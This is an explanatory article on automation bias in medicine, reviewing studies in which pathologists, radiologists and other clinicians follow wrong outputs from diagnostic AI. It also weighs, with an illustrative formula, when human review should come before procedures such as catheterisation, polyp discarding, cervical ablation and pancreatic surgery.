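Hospitals usually rely on a human reviewer to catch a wrong automated reading before it affects treatment. Automation bias can lead the reviewer to make two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something the software missed, perhaps because the software left the image unmarked. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a wrong answer from the software.

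The software's answer can also influence a reviewer who doesn't accept it. In anchoring, the first number a person sees shifts their own estimate toward it. A pathologist who would have estimated 20% alone may write 30% after seeing the software's estimate of 40%.

Review protects patients only when the reviewer is right about cases the software gets wrong. A reviewer who misreads the same slides as the software adds little protection, however accurate she is overall. Seeing the software's output can make her errors more like the software's, because she may repeat mistakes she would not have made alone.

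### Pathologists and the 7% figure

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested this on 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. More than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before they run genetic tests on a tumour, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

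The participants first estimated the percentage in 20 images without the AI. Two weeks later, they saw the same images with the AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-detection program that was very accurate on about half of the images and made realistic errors on the others.

With AI, the average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, a participant switched to the AI's side of that threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates.

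When the AI led participants to move their estimates across the cutoff for running the test, they moved to the wrong side more often than to the right one, even though their average error fell. Most of the improvement must have come from changes that did not cross the cutoff. For example, if the true figure is 55%, revising an estimate from 70% to 60% reduces the error but doesn't affect whether the laboratory can run the test.

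The 7% also understates how often people followed wrong advice, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. If, for illustration, the AI had been wrong and the participant initially right in 100 of the 560 cases, the 38 reversals would mean that participants gave up a correct judgement in 38% of them. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. Some participants might have changed their minds about borderline images anyway, and practice may explain part of the lower average error.

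Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. They occurred in 19 of the 280 estimates made with a countdown and 19 of the 280 made without one. The average error in the reversed cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points versus 19.4 without it), but 19 cases per group are too few to rule out chance.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis of the same experiment, examined cases where the AI repeated a participant's mistake. It modelled the final estimate as a weighted sum of the participant's first estimate and the AI's. When the first estimate was wrong and the AI's was within 15 points of it, with an error in the same direction, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the participant's 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI agreed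 with their mistake (3.87 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

These weights are approximate, because the influence of two similar numbers is hard to separate and the analysis included only cases where the final estimate was also wrong. But the pattern matters for review, since a second opinion needs to expose shared mistakes. In another study that the companion paper cites, physicians used AI to assess the risk of recurrent ear infections. Almost none revised a wrong decision after the AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

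### What the 2026 analysis adds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the same 28 participants to measure anchoring and the effects of experience and confidence, so it does not independently confirm the 7% figure. But an older review that it cites found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

| AI-assisted estimates | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of AI estimate |
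|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the participant | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the participant | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the overall weights, a participant who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would revise her estimate to roughly 29%, above the 25% threshold. She would not have accepted the AI's answer, but the laboratory might now run a test on an unsuitable sample.

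Giving the AI some weight is reasonable, because averaging two estimates with independent errors usually improves accuracy. The last two rows show that the participants could partly distinguish good advice from bad. But they still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance averaged 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands, so it would be about 0.18 lower for someone with over 15 years of experience than for someone with under five. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimate also relied on the AI slightly less.

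Confidence in the AI-assisted estimate had the opposite association with reliance, which was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it. A hospital therefore can't treat a reviewer's confidence in the final answer as evidence that she checked it independently.

### Mammogram readers

The largest effects come from an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each one and were told it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

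| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly. The study did not test the radiologists without AI suggestions, so the gap in accuracy between correctly and wrongly labelled mammograms combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the AI was also simulated, and the results do not carry over directly to everyday practice.

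A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial program and did measure unaided reading. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

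When the AI failed to mark a cancer (an error of omission), the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that the readers' gaze also settled on fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47), a small difference that is consistent with a less thorough search.

False alarms did not have this effect. Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which the AI placed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when they read it alone, but two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

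False alarms can also mislead people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. In a newer mammography study in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

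In the German screening study PRAIM, readers were doing routine work, and the possible effect of the "normal" tag also fits the pattern of missed cancers.

### Explanations and warnings

A reviewer might catch more errors if the software showed what its answer was based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease.

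A standard AI model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations did not significantly reduce this harm, even though they exposed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

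Explanations also add little when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with AI. Adding a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Clinicians may follow wrong AI advice even after being told that the system is unreliable, as they did in chest X-ray research cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

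### Better on average, worse when the AI is wrong

The neurosurgeons were more accurate with AI, and so were the pathologists on average. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a similar result from a 2025 eye-tracking study, in which AI also directed radiologists' attention towards suspicious areas. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the study's 12 radiologists, reading 150 mammograms, had a sensitivity of 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and reading time hardly changed.

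AI that misleads people when it is wrong can still help on average if it is right often enough. Taib and colleagues found that readers' detection fell by 32 points for cancers the AI had missed. With a loss that large, an AI that misses 10% of cancers will help readers find more cancers overall only if it raises their detection of the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points. If the AI misses 35%, as in the British test set, the gain on the others must exceed 17 points.

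The same arithmetic applies to the results in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. If a model raised a reviewer's accuracy by 4.4 points for most patients but was biased for the rest and lowered it by 11.3 points, average accuracy would rise as long as the second group made up less than 28% of patients. A hospital that looked only at the average would not notice the harm to that group, who would gain nothing from the reviewer's better accuracy with everyone else.

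The experiments with many wrong AI outputs measure what human review adds when the software fails, so they do not predict how AI will affect a whole screening programme. The Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers with AI than without, among women who were not selected to expose the software's mistakes.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who works with AI every day may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it regularly. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after.

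The doctors were experienced, so the fall is hard to attribute to a lack of training. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed.

If the effect is real, it weakens the usual fallback of having a person take over when the software fails. It could also mislead researchers, because comparing AI-assisted with unaided reading makes AI look better if the unaided readers have lost some of their skill.

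### Designs that could make review more effective

Reviewers could record their own reading before they see the AI's. MASAI used a similar order, with radiologists reading each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). PRAIM's safety net also came after the radiologist's own reading. Neither study compared this order with showing the marks immediately, so the benefit of the order itself is unknown.

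People who record their own reading before seeing the AI's may still revise it badly. Nigerian health workers who wrote a plan before they saw a language model's advice were only slightly better than chance at choosing which suggestions to follow. Recording a first reading also takes time and may make people cling to their first answer. Its clearest benefit is that the hospital can count how often the AI corrected a judgement and how often it made one worse, as long as nobody can edit the first reading afterwards.

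A second reader who never sees the AI's output gives stronger protection. In the British study, readers found 39% of the cancers the AI had missed when they saw its output, and 71% when they read without AI. At those rates, two readers who both see the output would together find 63% of these cancers. If one of them reads without AI, they would find 82%. Both totals assume that the readers' errors are otherwise unrelated, so the real figures would be lower.

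Reading every examination a second time would use up much of the time that AI is meant to save. Someone also has to settle disagreements between the two readings, as panels do in breast screening.

Hospitals could also plant test cases with known AI errors among the ordinary ones. Researchers have done this by adding false labels to software's output on images of dividing cells, and Rosbach and colleagues report that experts failed to reject a significant number of them. This shows that planted errors can expose weak review, but not that they make reviewers more careful with real cases. Planting errors would also take up reviewers' time, and hospitals would have to keep the planted results out of patients' records.

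A test with few cases gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. Measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points takes almost 100 cases. The hospital could pool results across reviewers, but would then learn little about any one of them.

Lower caseloads might help because they leave more time for each case. The pathologists relied on the AI somewhat more under a countdown (0.54 against 0.48 on the same scale). But the countdown did not make them give up more correct judgements, and having ten seconds per image differs from facing a long list of cases at the end of a shift. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers with fewer cases catch more errors.

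Letting AI remove the easy cases would reduce the caseload but also change the mix of cases radiologists read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for recalling a woman. A programme that changes the mix should therefore remeasure its readers' performance.

The British researchers suggest that developers set thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. However, more marks may mean longer reading times. The median was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, a difference that would add 15 minutes for every 100 such mammograms. Some of that difference may arise because cases with many marks are harder to read.

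Finally, a hospital can audit how often reviewers disagree with the AI, which takes little effort because the software can log it. But the disagreement rate alone doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would overrule it in those 50 cases. A reviewer who overruled 50 outputs at random would have the same 5% disagreement rate but would catch only two or three of the errors. A very low rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that reviewers accept whatever it outputs.

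### What a hospital would need to measure

To interpret disagreements, the hospital needs to know who was right. Biopsy results or later diagnoses can settle some cases, and experts who have not seen the AI's output can re-read others. With that information, it can calculate these measures:

| Measure | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| Share of missed findings that reviewers catch | Cases where the AI missed disease |
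| Share of false alarms that reviewers reject | Cases where the AI flagged healthy patients |
| Share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overrule | Cases where the AI was right |
| Judgements corrected and judgements spoiled after seeing the AI | A locked first reading and the final one |
| Reviewers' accuracy without AI, year by year | A regular test set read without AI |

Missed findings and false alarms need separate rows because the British readers became worse at catching missed findings but better at rejecting false alarms. The third measure covers the tendency to reject an algorithm's information, which is the opposite of automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls this algorithmic aversion. A reviewer who overruled everything would catch every error but make the software useless.

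The fourth measure requires a first reading without the AI because a wrong final answer doesn't show that the AI caused the error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This method is simple, but it includes residents who would have made the same mistake on their own.

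The hospital should also break the results down by reviewers' experience and check outputs that reviewers accepted, not just those they overruled. Real errors may be too rare for precise results. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 errors, so the measured catch rate could be off by roughly 20 percentage points either way. Planting errors can provide more cases, but the hospital would still need the random sample to check that the planted errors resemble the software's real ones.

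## When human review should come before an invasive procedure

A hospital that knows how many AI errors its reviewers catch still has to decide when to require review. Review before an invasive procedure spares some patients a procedure they don't need, but it takes time, and reviewers sometimes stop a procedure that the patient needed.

### Weighing review against delay

Suppose software recommends a procedure and a person could check the recommendation first. The check is worth its cost if

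e × c × L > D + (1 − e) × f × M

The left side is the harm that review prevents and the right side is the harm it causes. The values below are invented for illustration, with all harms in the same arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Chance that the recommendation is wrong | 0.1 |
| c | Share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops | 0.6 |
| L | Harm of a needless procedure | 10 |
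| f | Share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly stops | 0.03 |
| M | Harm of a missed treatment | 8 |
| D | Harm of the delay, averaged over all patients | 0.05 or 0.5 |

With the shorter delay, review prevents 0.60 units of harm per patient and causes 0.27, so it reduces harm overall. With the longer delay, an equally good reviewer still prevents 0.60 units, but review causes 0.72, so it increases harm overall. For review to prevent at least as much harm as it causes, the reviewer would need to stop at least 27% of the wrong recommendations with the shorter delay and 72% with the longer one.

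By the same formula and with these values, review with a short delay is worthwhile only if more than about 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong. With a long delay, the threshold is about 12%.

In this example, the procedure would be justified on average even without review, because nine in ten patients need it. Review helps only if the reviewer can identify the patients who don't need it. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, which a hospital could add to D, and it covers only recommendations to act, so a wrong all-clear needs a separate calculation.

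### Heart tracings that call in the catheter team

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. When a clot blocks a coronary artery, a part of the tracing called the ST segment often rises. Doctors call a heart attack with this sign a STEMI. A specialist team then threads a catheter through an artery to the heart, injects dye to find the blockage, and usually opens it with a balloon. Because heart muscle dies while the artery is blocked, an emergency doctor or paramedic often calls in the team based on the tracing. A cardiologist can cancel the call.

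That check may stop few false call-outs. Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, studied 304 call-outs at a Houston hospital. Of these, 118 (38.8%) were false, meaning that the patient had no newly blocked or narrowed artery that met the study's criteria. Cardiologists cancelled five call-outs, of which four were false (about 3% of all false call-outs) and one was for a patient who did have a heart attack. Elsewhere, cardiologists reportedly cancel as many as 60% of call-outs. *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review of ECG transmission from ambulances, finds that a positive reading is more often right when a specialist reads the tracing remotely than when the crew decides alone.

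Some patients still need a procedure after a false call-out. In Houston, 31 of the 118 patients had a balloon, a stent or bypass surgery. Hospitals count false call-outs differently. *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform* reports a rate of only about 10% at one centre, which did not count patients whose tracing justified the procedure but who had no blocked vessel.

Cooper and colleagues ran the tracings through Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the company Powerful Medical. It would have cancelled far more of the false call-outs than the cardiologists did, but also some of the real ones. Two larger American studies allow the same comparison. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* summarises one, a registry of 1,032 call-outs. The other is *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*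 (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | False call-outs the AI would have cancelled | Patients with a culprit artery it would have cancelled | False cancelled per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 86 of 118 | 20 of 186 | 4.3 |
| Registry of 1,032 call-outs | about 349 of 431 | about 48 of 601 | 7 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | 106 of 133 | 128 of 2,076 | 0.8 |

Letting the AI cancel call-outs would add almost no delay, so D is close to zero. On the Houston figures, it would do more good than harm only if cancelling the call-out for a real heart attack were less than 4.3 times as bad as performing a needless catheter procedure. Cancelling is probably much worse than that, even though doctors would catch some of these heart attacks later from blood tests.

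In Sharkey and colleagues' figures, an AI reading of "no blockage" was wrong more often than it was right. This was because 82% of all the patients in the study had a culprit artery, not because the AI was worse. It recognised 93.8% of the patients who had one. When disease is this common, even a fairly good negative reading leaves a large chance that the patient has it. The share was high partly because the study left out call-outs that a cardiologist had already cancelled. The table also omits 314 patients who had heart muscle damage but no culprit artery, because it is unclear whether cancelling their procedures would have been right. The AI would have cancelled the procedures of 121 of these patients.

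The AI missed 128 patients with a culprit artery, and in 46 of them that artery was completely or almost completely blocked. A cardiologist re-read the 128 tracings and found that 81 showed a pattern that justified calling the team. A negative reading from the AI is therefore a reason to look again, but not to cancel. Cooper and colleagues likewise say that the AI should not be a stand-alone test. All three studies applied the AI retrospectively, so they model its effect instead of observing it. One of Sharkey's co-authors is Powerful Medical's chief medical officer.

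The AI can also call in the team instead of cancelling the call. ARISE, a trial at a hospital in Taiwan, assigned 43,994 patients by date to AI-read tracings or usual care. According to MDedge's *AI-ECG gets STEMI patients to cath lab sooner*, a high-risk reading alerted both the front-line doctor and the cardiologist on duty, who then called in the team. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) reports that the time from tracing to catheter laboratory was 43.3 minutes with AI and 52.3 without. Only 145 patients had a STEMI, so the trial provides little evidence about deaths. About 88% of the alarms were right, which makes e about 0.12, close to the value in the illustration. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how long it takes.

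Other programs raise many more false alarms. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested one at a hospital in Busan, South Korea, by showing its output to doctors on alternate days. The program detected 96.7% of STEMIs, compared with 68.3% for doctors alone, but its specificity was lower (75.9% against 84.5%). Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 such patients had a STEMI. The program would flag 48 of them, along with about 229 patients who did not have one. No hospital could call in a team without review when about four out of five alarms are false. Doctors kept the decision in this study, and the time from arrival to opening the artery was still about seven minutes shorter on days with AI. Deaths in hospital were about 17% with or without it.

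AI may be most useful for patients who have a blocked artery but no ST elevation. NDTV's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Shows Higher Accuracy In Identifying Occlusive Heart Attack* reports an Italian study of 1,490 patients with suspected heart attacks but no ST elevation. The AI flagged 108 patients, 17 of whom had no blockage, and missed 27 who had one. Patients without ST elevation often wait for blood results, so a cardiologist can spend a few minutes reviewing a flagged tracing and still get them treated sooner than usual.

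The Taiwanese alarm suggests a way to keep review without the delay. The hospital can call in the team at once, and the cardiologist can examine the tracing while the team prepares. If the alarm is false, the cardiologist stops the procedure before anyone punctures an artery. A false alarm then wastes the staff's time but does not harm the patient. Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the FDA had authorised Queen of Hearts to notify clinicians of suspected heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist, a use that fits this arrangement.

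### Polyps that the doctor could leave or discard

During a colonoscopy, doctors often find polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. Polyps called adenomas can turn into cancer, but small hyperplastic polyps in the last part of the bowel very rarely do. Doctors usually remove nearly all polyps and send them to a pathologist. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* estimates that removing 2,000 polyps of up to 5 mm prevents less than one cancer.

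Software can now classify a polyp on the screen during the examination, which allows two shortcuts. The doctor can leave a polyp that looks hyperplastic in place, or remove one that looks like an adenoma and discard it without sending it to a pathologist.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) accepts leaving tiny polyps in place if the visual diagnosis has a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 80%. It accepts discarding them after removal if sensitivity and specificity are both at least 80%. The lower sensitivity threshold makes sense because a removed adenoma can no longer grow. A wrong diagnosis may bring the patient back too early or too late for the next colonoscopy, but an adenoma left in the bowel could still become a cancer. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) wants any device used to decide which polyps to leave in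 place to have a negative predictive value of at least 90%.

AI assistance has not clearly raised doctors above these thresholds. *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* covers 1,827 tiny polyps from routine practice between 2021 and 2025. Doctors using AI had a sensitivity of 85.6% for adenomas, no different from that of doctors without it. This meets the ESGE threshold for discarding polyps but not the one for leaving them in place. However, the thresholds apply to the last part of the bowel, and the study included polyps from all parts. Doctors also chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups of polyps may have differed.

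Both L and M in the formula are small for tiny polyps. Removing one does little harm, and *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps* cites a risk of invasive cancer as low as 0.009% in polyps of up to 5 mm. Pathologists already miss some polyps because doctors fail to retrieve 6–8% of those they remove. A hospital that sends every tiny polyp to a pathologist spends a great deal to correct errors that rarely matter.

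Even so, hospitals in Europe and the United States rarely discard polyps unexamined, mostly because doctors fear being sued by a patient who later claims that a cancer began in a discarded polyp. An error in the formula harms the patient, but the doctor may also face legal costs that the formula leaves out.

A hospital can audit a sample of polyps afterwards instead of having pathologists examine every one. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* notes that ESGE guidelines recommend auditing visual diagnoses, but that it is unclear how to conduct these audits or how accurate auditors are when they review recordings. A hospital could get a more reliable answer for removed polyps by sending a random sample to a pathologist. A polyp left in the bowel provides no tissue to check, so only the doctor holding the endoscope can review that decision before the examination ends.

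### Cervical treatment at the screening visit

In many clinics in poorer countries, a nurse examines the cervix and treats any suspicious area in the same visit, because a woman asked to return may not come back. The usual treatment is ablation, which destroys the tissue with heat or cold. For some women, a surgeon or nurse instead cuts out the area with a wire loop.

*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* describes a programme in Lusaka where about 25% of women screen positive on the nurse's examination, and about 60% of the women who are treated have ablation. The researchers also tested samples for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancers, and used a program called automated visual evaluation to assess smartphone photographs of the cervix. Neither result affected the women's care. In an earlier study of 8,204 Zambian women,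 *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, the program had an AUROC of 0.91 and a sensitivity of 85% for CIN2+ (moderate precancer or worse).

Ablation leaves no specimen, so if the program wrongly selects a healthy woman, a pathologist cannot discover the mistake afterwards. If a woman has an invasive cancer, ablation may treat only the surface and leave the rest to grow. A wire loop removes the tissue in one piece, so a laboratory can still examine it.

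Diagnostic AI could correctly identify precancer in a woman for whom ablation is the wrong treatment, so a nurse has to check that ablation is suitable before the procedure. In the Ghanaian project described in *A collaborative cervical precancer screening strategy with concurrent HPV genotyping*, a woman can have immediate ablation only if the nurse can see the whole area where precancer develops, the probe can reach all of the lesion, the lesion covers less than 75% of the cervix, and nothing suggests invasive cancer. *A hybrid type III effectiveness–implementation study designed to test implementation best practices* sets out a similar check for women in Mozambique with a positive HPV test.

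The timing of the review matters more than its thoroughness. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the women the program selects have no precancer, that missing a precancer is ten times as bad as a needless ablation, and that a reviewer stops 60% of the needless ablations. Review then prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 units of harm per woman selected. If women have to return for treatment after a specialist has reviewed the photographs, and 20% do not come back, the delay causes 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.0 units of harm. If a nurse decides on the spot and wrongly turns away 2% of the women who need treatment, those errors cause only 0.1. Review by the nurse is therefore worthwhile, but review that requires a second visit does more harm than good, even if the specialist is better at it.

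A second test can reduce needless treatment during the same clinic visit. In the strategy described in *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study*, women first test themselves for HPV. If the result is positive, the clinic uses both the type of virus and the program's reading of the image to decide on treatment. The virus test and the image reading are likely to be wrong for different reasons, so combining them adds more information than reading one photograph twice. Clinics can also use stricter cut-offs for the virus test. In the South African study *Point-of-care testing with Xpert HPV for single-visit, screen-and-treat for cervical cancer prevention*, this reduced the share of women who qualified for treatment from 28.0% to 17.3%, although some of those excluded may have had precancer.

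Nobody has yet shown that the combined strategy works better than current practice. *Clinical Impact of HPV Self-Sampling and Molecular Biomarkers on Cervical Cancer Screening*, a 2026 review, notes that no one has reported a prospective comparison within an organised screening programme.

### CompCyst-AI and pancreatic surgery

Scans taken for other reasons often reveal cysts in the pancreas. Most never cause harm, but some turn into a cancer that is usually fatal, and removing them requires major surgery. Doctors currently use guidelines to decide whether to operate. *Strategy for early diagnosis of pancreatic cancer* explains that, under the Fukuoka guidelines, surgeons should remove a cyst with high-risk features such as a solid nodule that takes up contrast dye or a very wide main duct. Less worrying features call for an ultrasound examination from inside the stomach, sometimes with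 a needle sample of the cyst fluid.

CompCyst-AI combines mutations and proteins in the cyst fluid with clinical features and recommends surgery, surveillance or no further follow-up. The Pathologist's *Surgery or Surveillance?* (2025) reports on a study of 862 patients at four institutions. Researchers trained the program on 380 cases and tested it on 392 others. Its recommendation matched the one indicated by the pathology in 72% of the test cases, while the care patients actually received matched in 52%. It recognised 90% of the patients who needed surgery for cancer or severe precancer.

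The researchers could know the right answer only for patients who had already had the operation, so they tested the program only on cysts worrying enough for surgeons to remove. Suppose that it also wrongly recommends surgery to 10% of the patients who do not need it (an illustrative figure). If 40% of patients need surgery, 86% of its recommendations to operate will be right. In a clinic where only 3% need it, 22% will be right.

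The new study may not be independent of the original one either. *The Landmark Series* reports that the 2019 study of an earlier version, CompCyst, also had 862 patients, and that researchers collected 85% of the fluid samples during surgery. Fluid drawn by needle before a decision about surgery might give different results. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Pancreatic Cystic Lesions* reports that in that study the test recognised the patients who needed surgery about as well as doctors did (91% against 89%), but could have prevented 60% of the unnecessary operations. Anne Marie Lennon, one of the test's developers, told The ASCO Post that it complements existing clinical and imaging criteria.

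Review before surgery is easy to justify here because a cyst that is not yet cancerous usually changes over months or years, while a specialist meeting takes days or weeks. D is therefore close to zero unless the patient already has signs of cancer. The meeting is worthwhile if it catches more than 20% of the errors, assuming that one in five recommendations to operate is wrong, that missed treatment is as bad as needless surgery, and that the specialists wrongly stop 5% of the operations patients need (again illustrative).

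A recommendation to stop follow-up also needs review, even though it doesn't lead to a procedure, because a discharged patient will not have another scan on which doctors could notice a mistake. *The Landmark Series* argues that current evidence does not support stopping surveillance of one common type of precancerous cyst, even after it has been stable for five years, because some risk of cancer remains.

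### Cancer surgery after an AI-assisted biopsy reading

If a pathologist uses AI to read a biopsy, an AI error can influence the last diagnosis before surgery. The pathologist who signs the report is currently the check on such errors. Many hospitals also have a second pathologist review certain diagnoses, or have their own pathologists re-read the slides when another hospital refers a patient for surgery.

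The evidence on second opinions comes mostly from pathologists working without AI. A 1999 study at Johns Hopkins Hospital examined 6,171 referred patients whose slides the hospital's pathologists had re-read before treatment. In 86 patients (1.4%), the second reading changed the diagnosis enough to substantially affect treatment or prognosis. That rate seems high enough to justify re-reading some slides before major surgery. Re-reading usually causes a delay of a few days.

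Second opinions are more useful for some diagnoses than for others. In a study published in 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to read breast biopsies and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel on 96% of invasive cancers, 84% of cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), and 48% of cases of atypia, in which some cells look abnormal but are not cancer.

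Elmore's group then used these readings to simulate several rules for second opinions. If every biopsy got one, with a third pathologist to settle disagreements, the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. The share did not fall significantly if only biopsies first read as invasive cancer got one. A hospital that reserves second opinions for patients facing the largest operations would therefore use them where pathologists rarely disagree. When the rule covered atypia, DCIS and invasive cancer, the share of benign biopsies that pathologists wrongly placed in a more serious category fell from 12.9% to 6.0%. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so both error rates are higher than in ordinary practice.

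AI may change which diagnoses need a second reading. It could lead pathologists to make errors on invasive cancers that they would not have made alone, so the second pathologist should read the slide without seeing the AI's output or the first diagnosis. A hospital could start with biopsies where the AI and the first pathologist disagreed, but it would also need to include some where they agreed, because both could have made the same mistake.

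### The coeliac rule that replaces a biopsy

In coeliac disease, gluten triggers an immune reaction that damages the small intestine. Doctors used to confirm the diagnosis with a biopsy, for which a child usually needs an endoscopy under sedation or a general anaesthetic. The 2020 guidelines of the European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition (ESPGHAN) let doctors diagnose many children without a biopsy. The child's level of antibodies against the enzyme tissue transglutaminase must be at least ten times the upper limit of normal, and a second blood sample must then test positive for endomysial antibodies.

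This rule involves no AI, but it shows how another test can substitute for a human reviewer. In a European study published in 2017, the combination of both tests and symptoms was right in 99.75% of children. If about 1 in 400 diagnoses is wrong, then even if a biopsy caught every error, performing one on every child would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis were about 400 times as bad as the biopsy. The treatment, a gluten-free diet, is a lifelong burden, but a child can stop it if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

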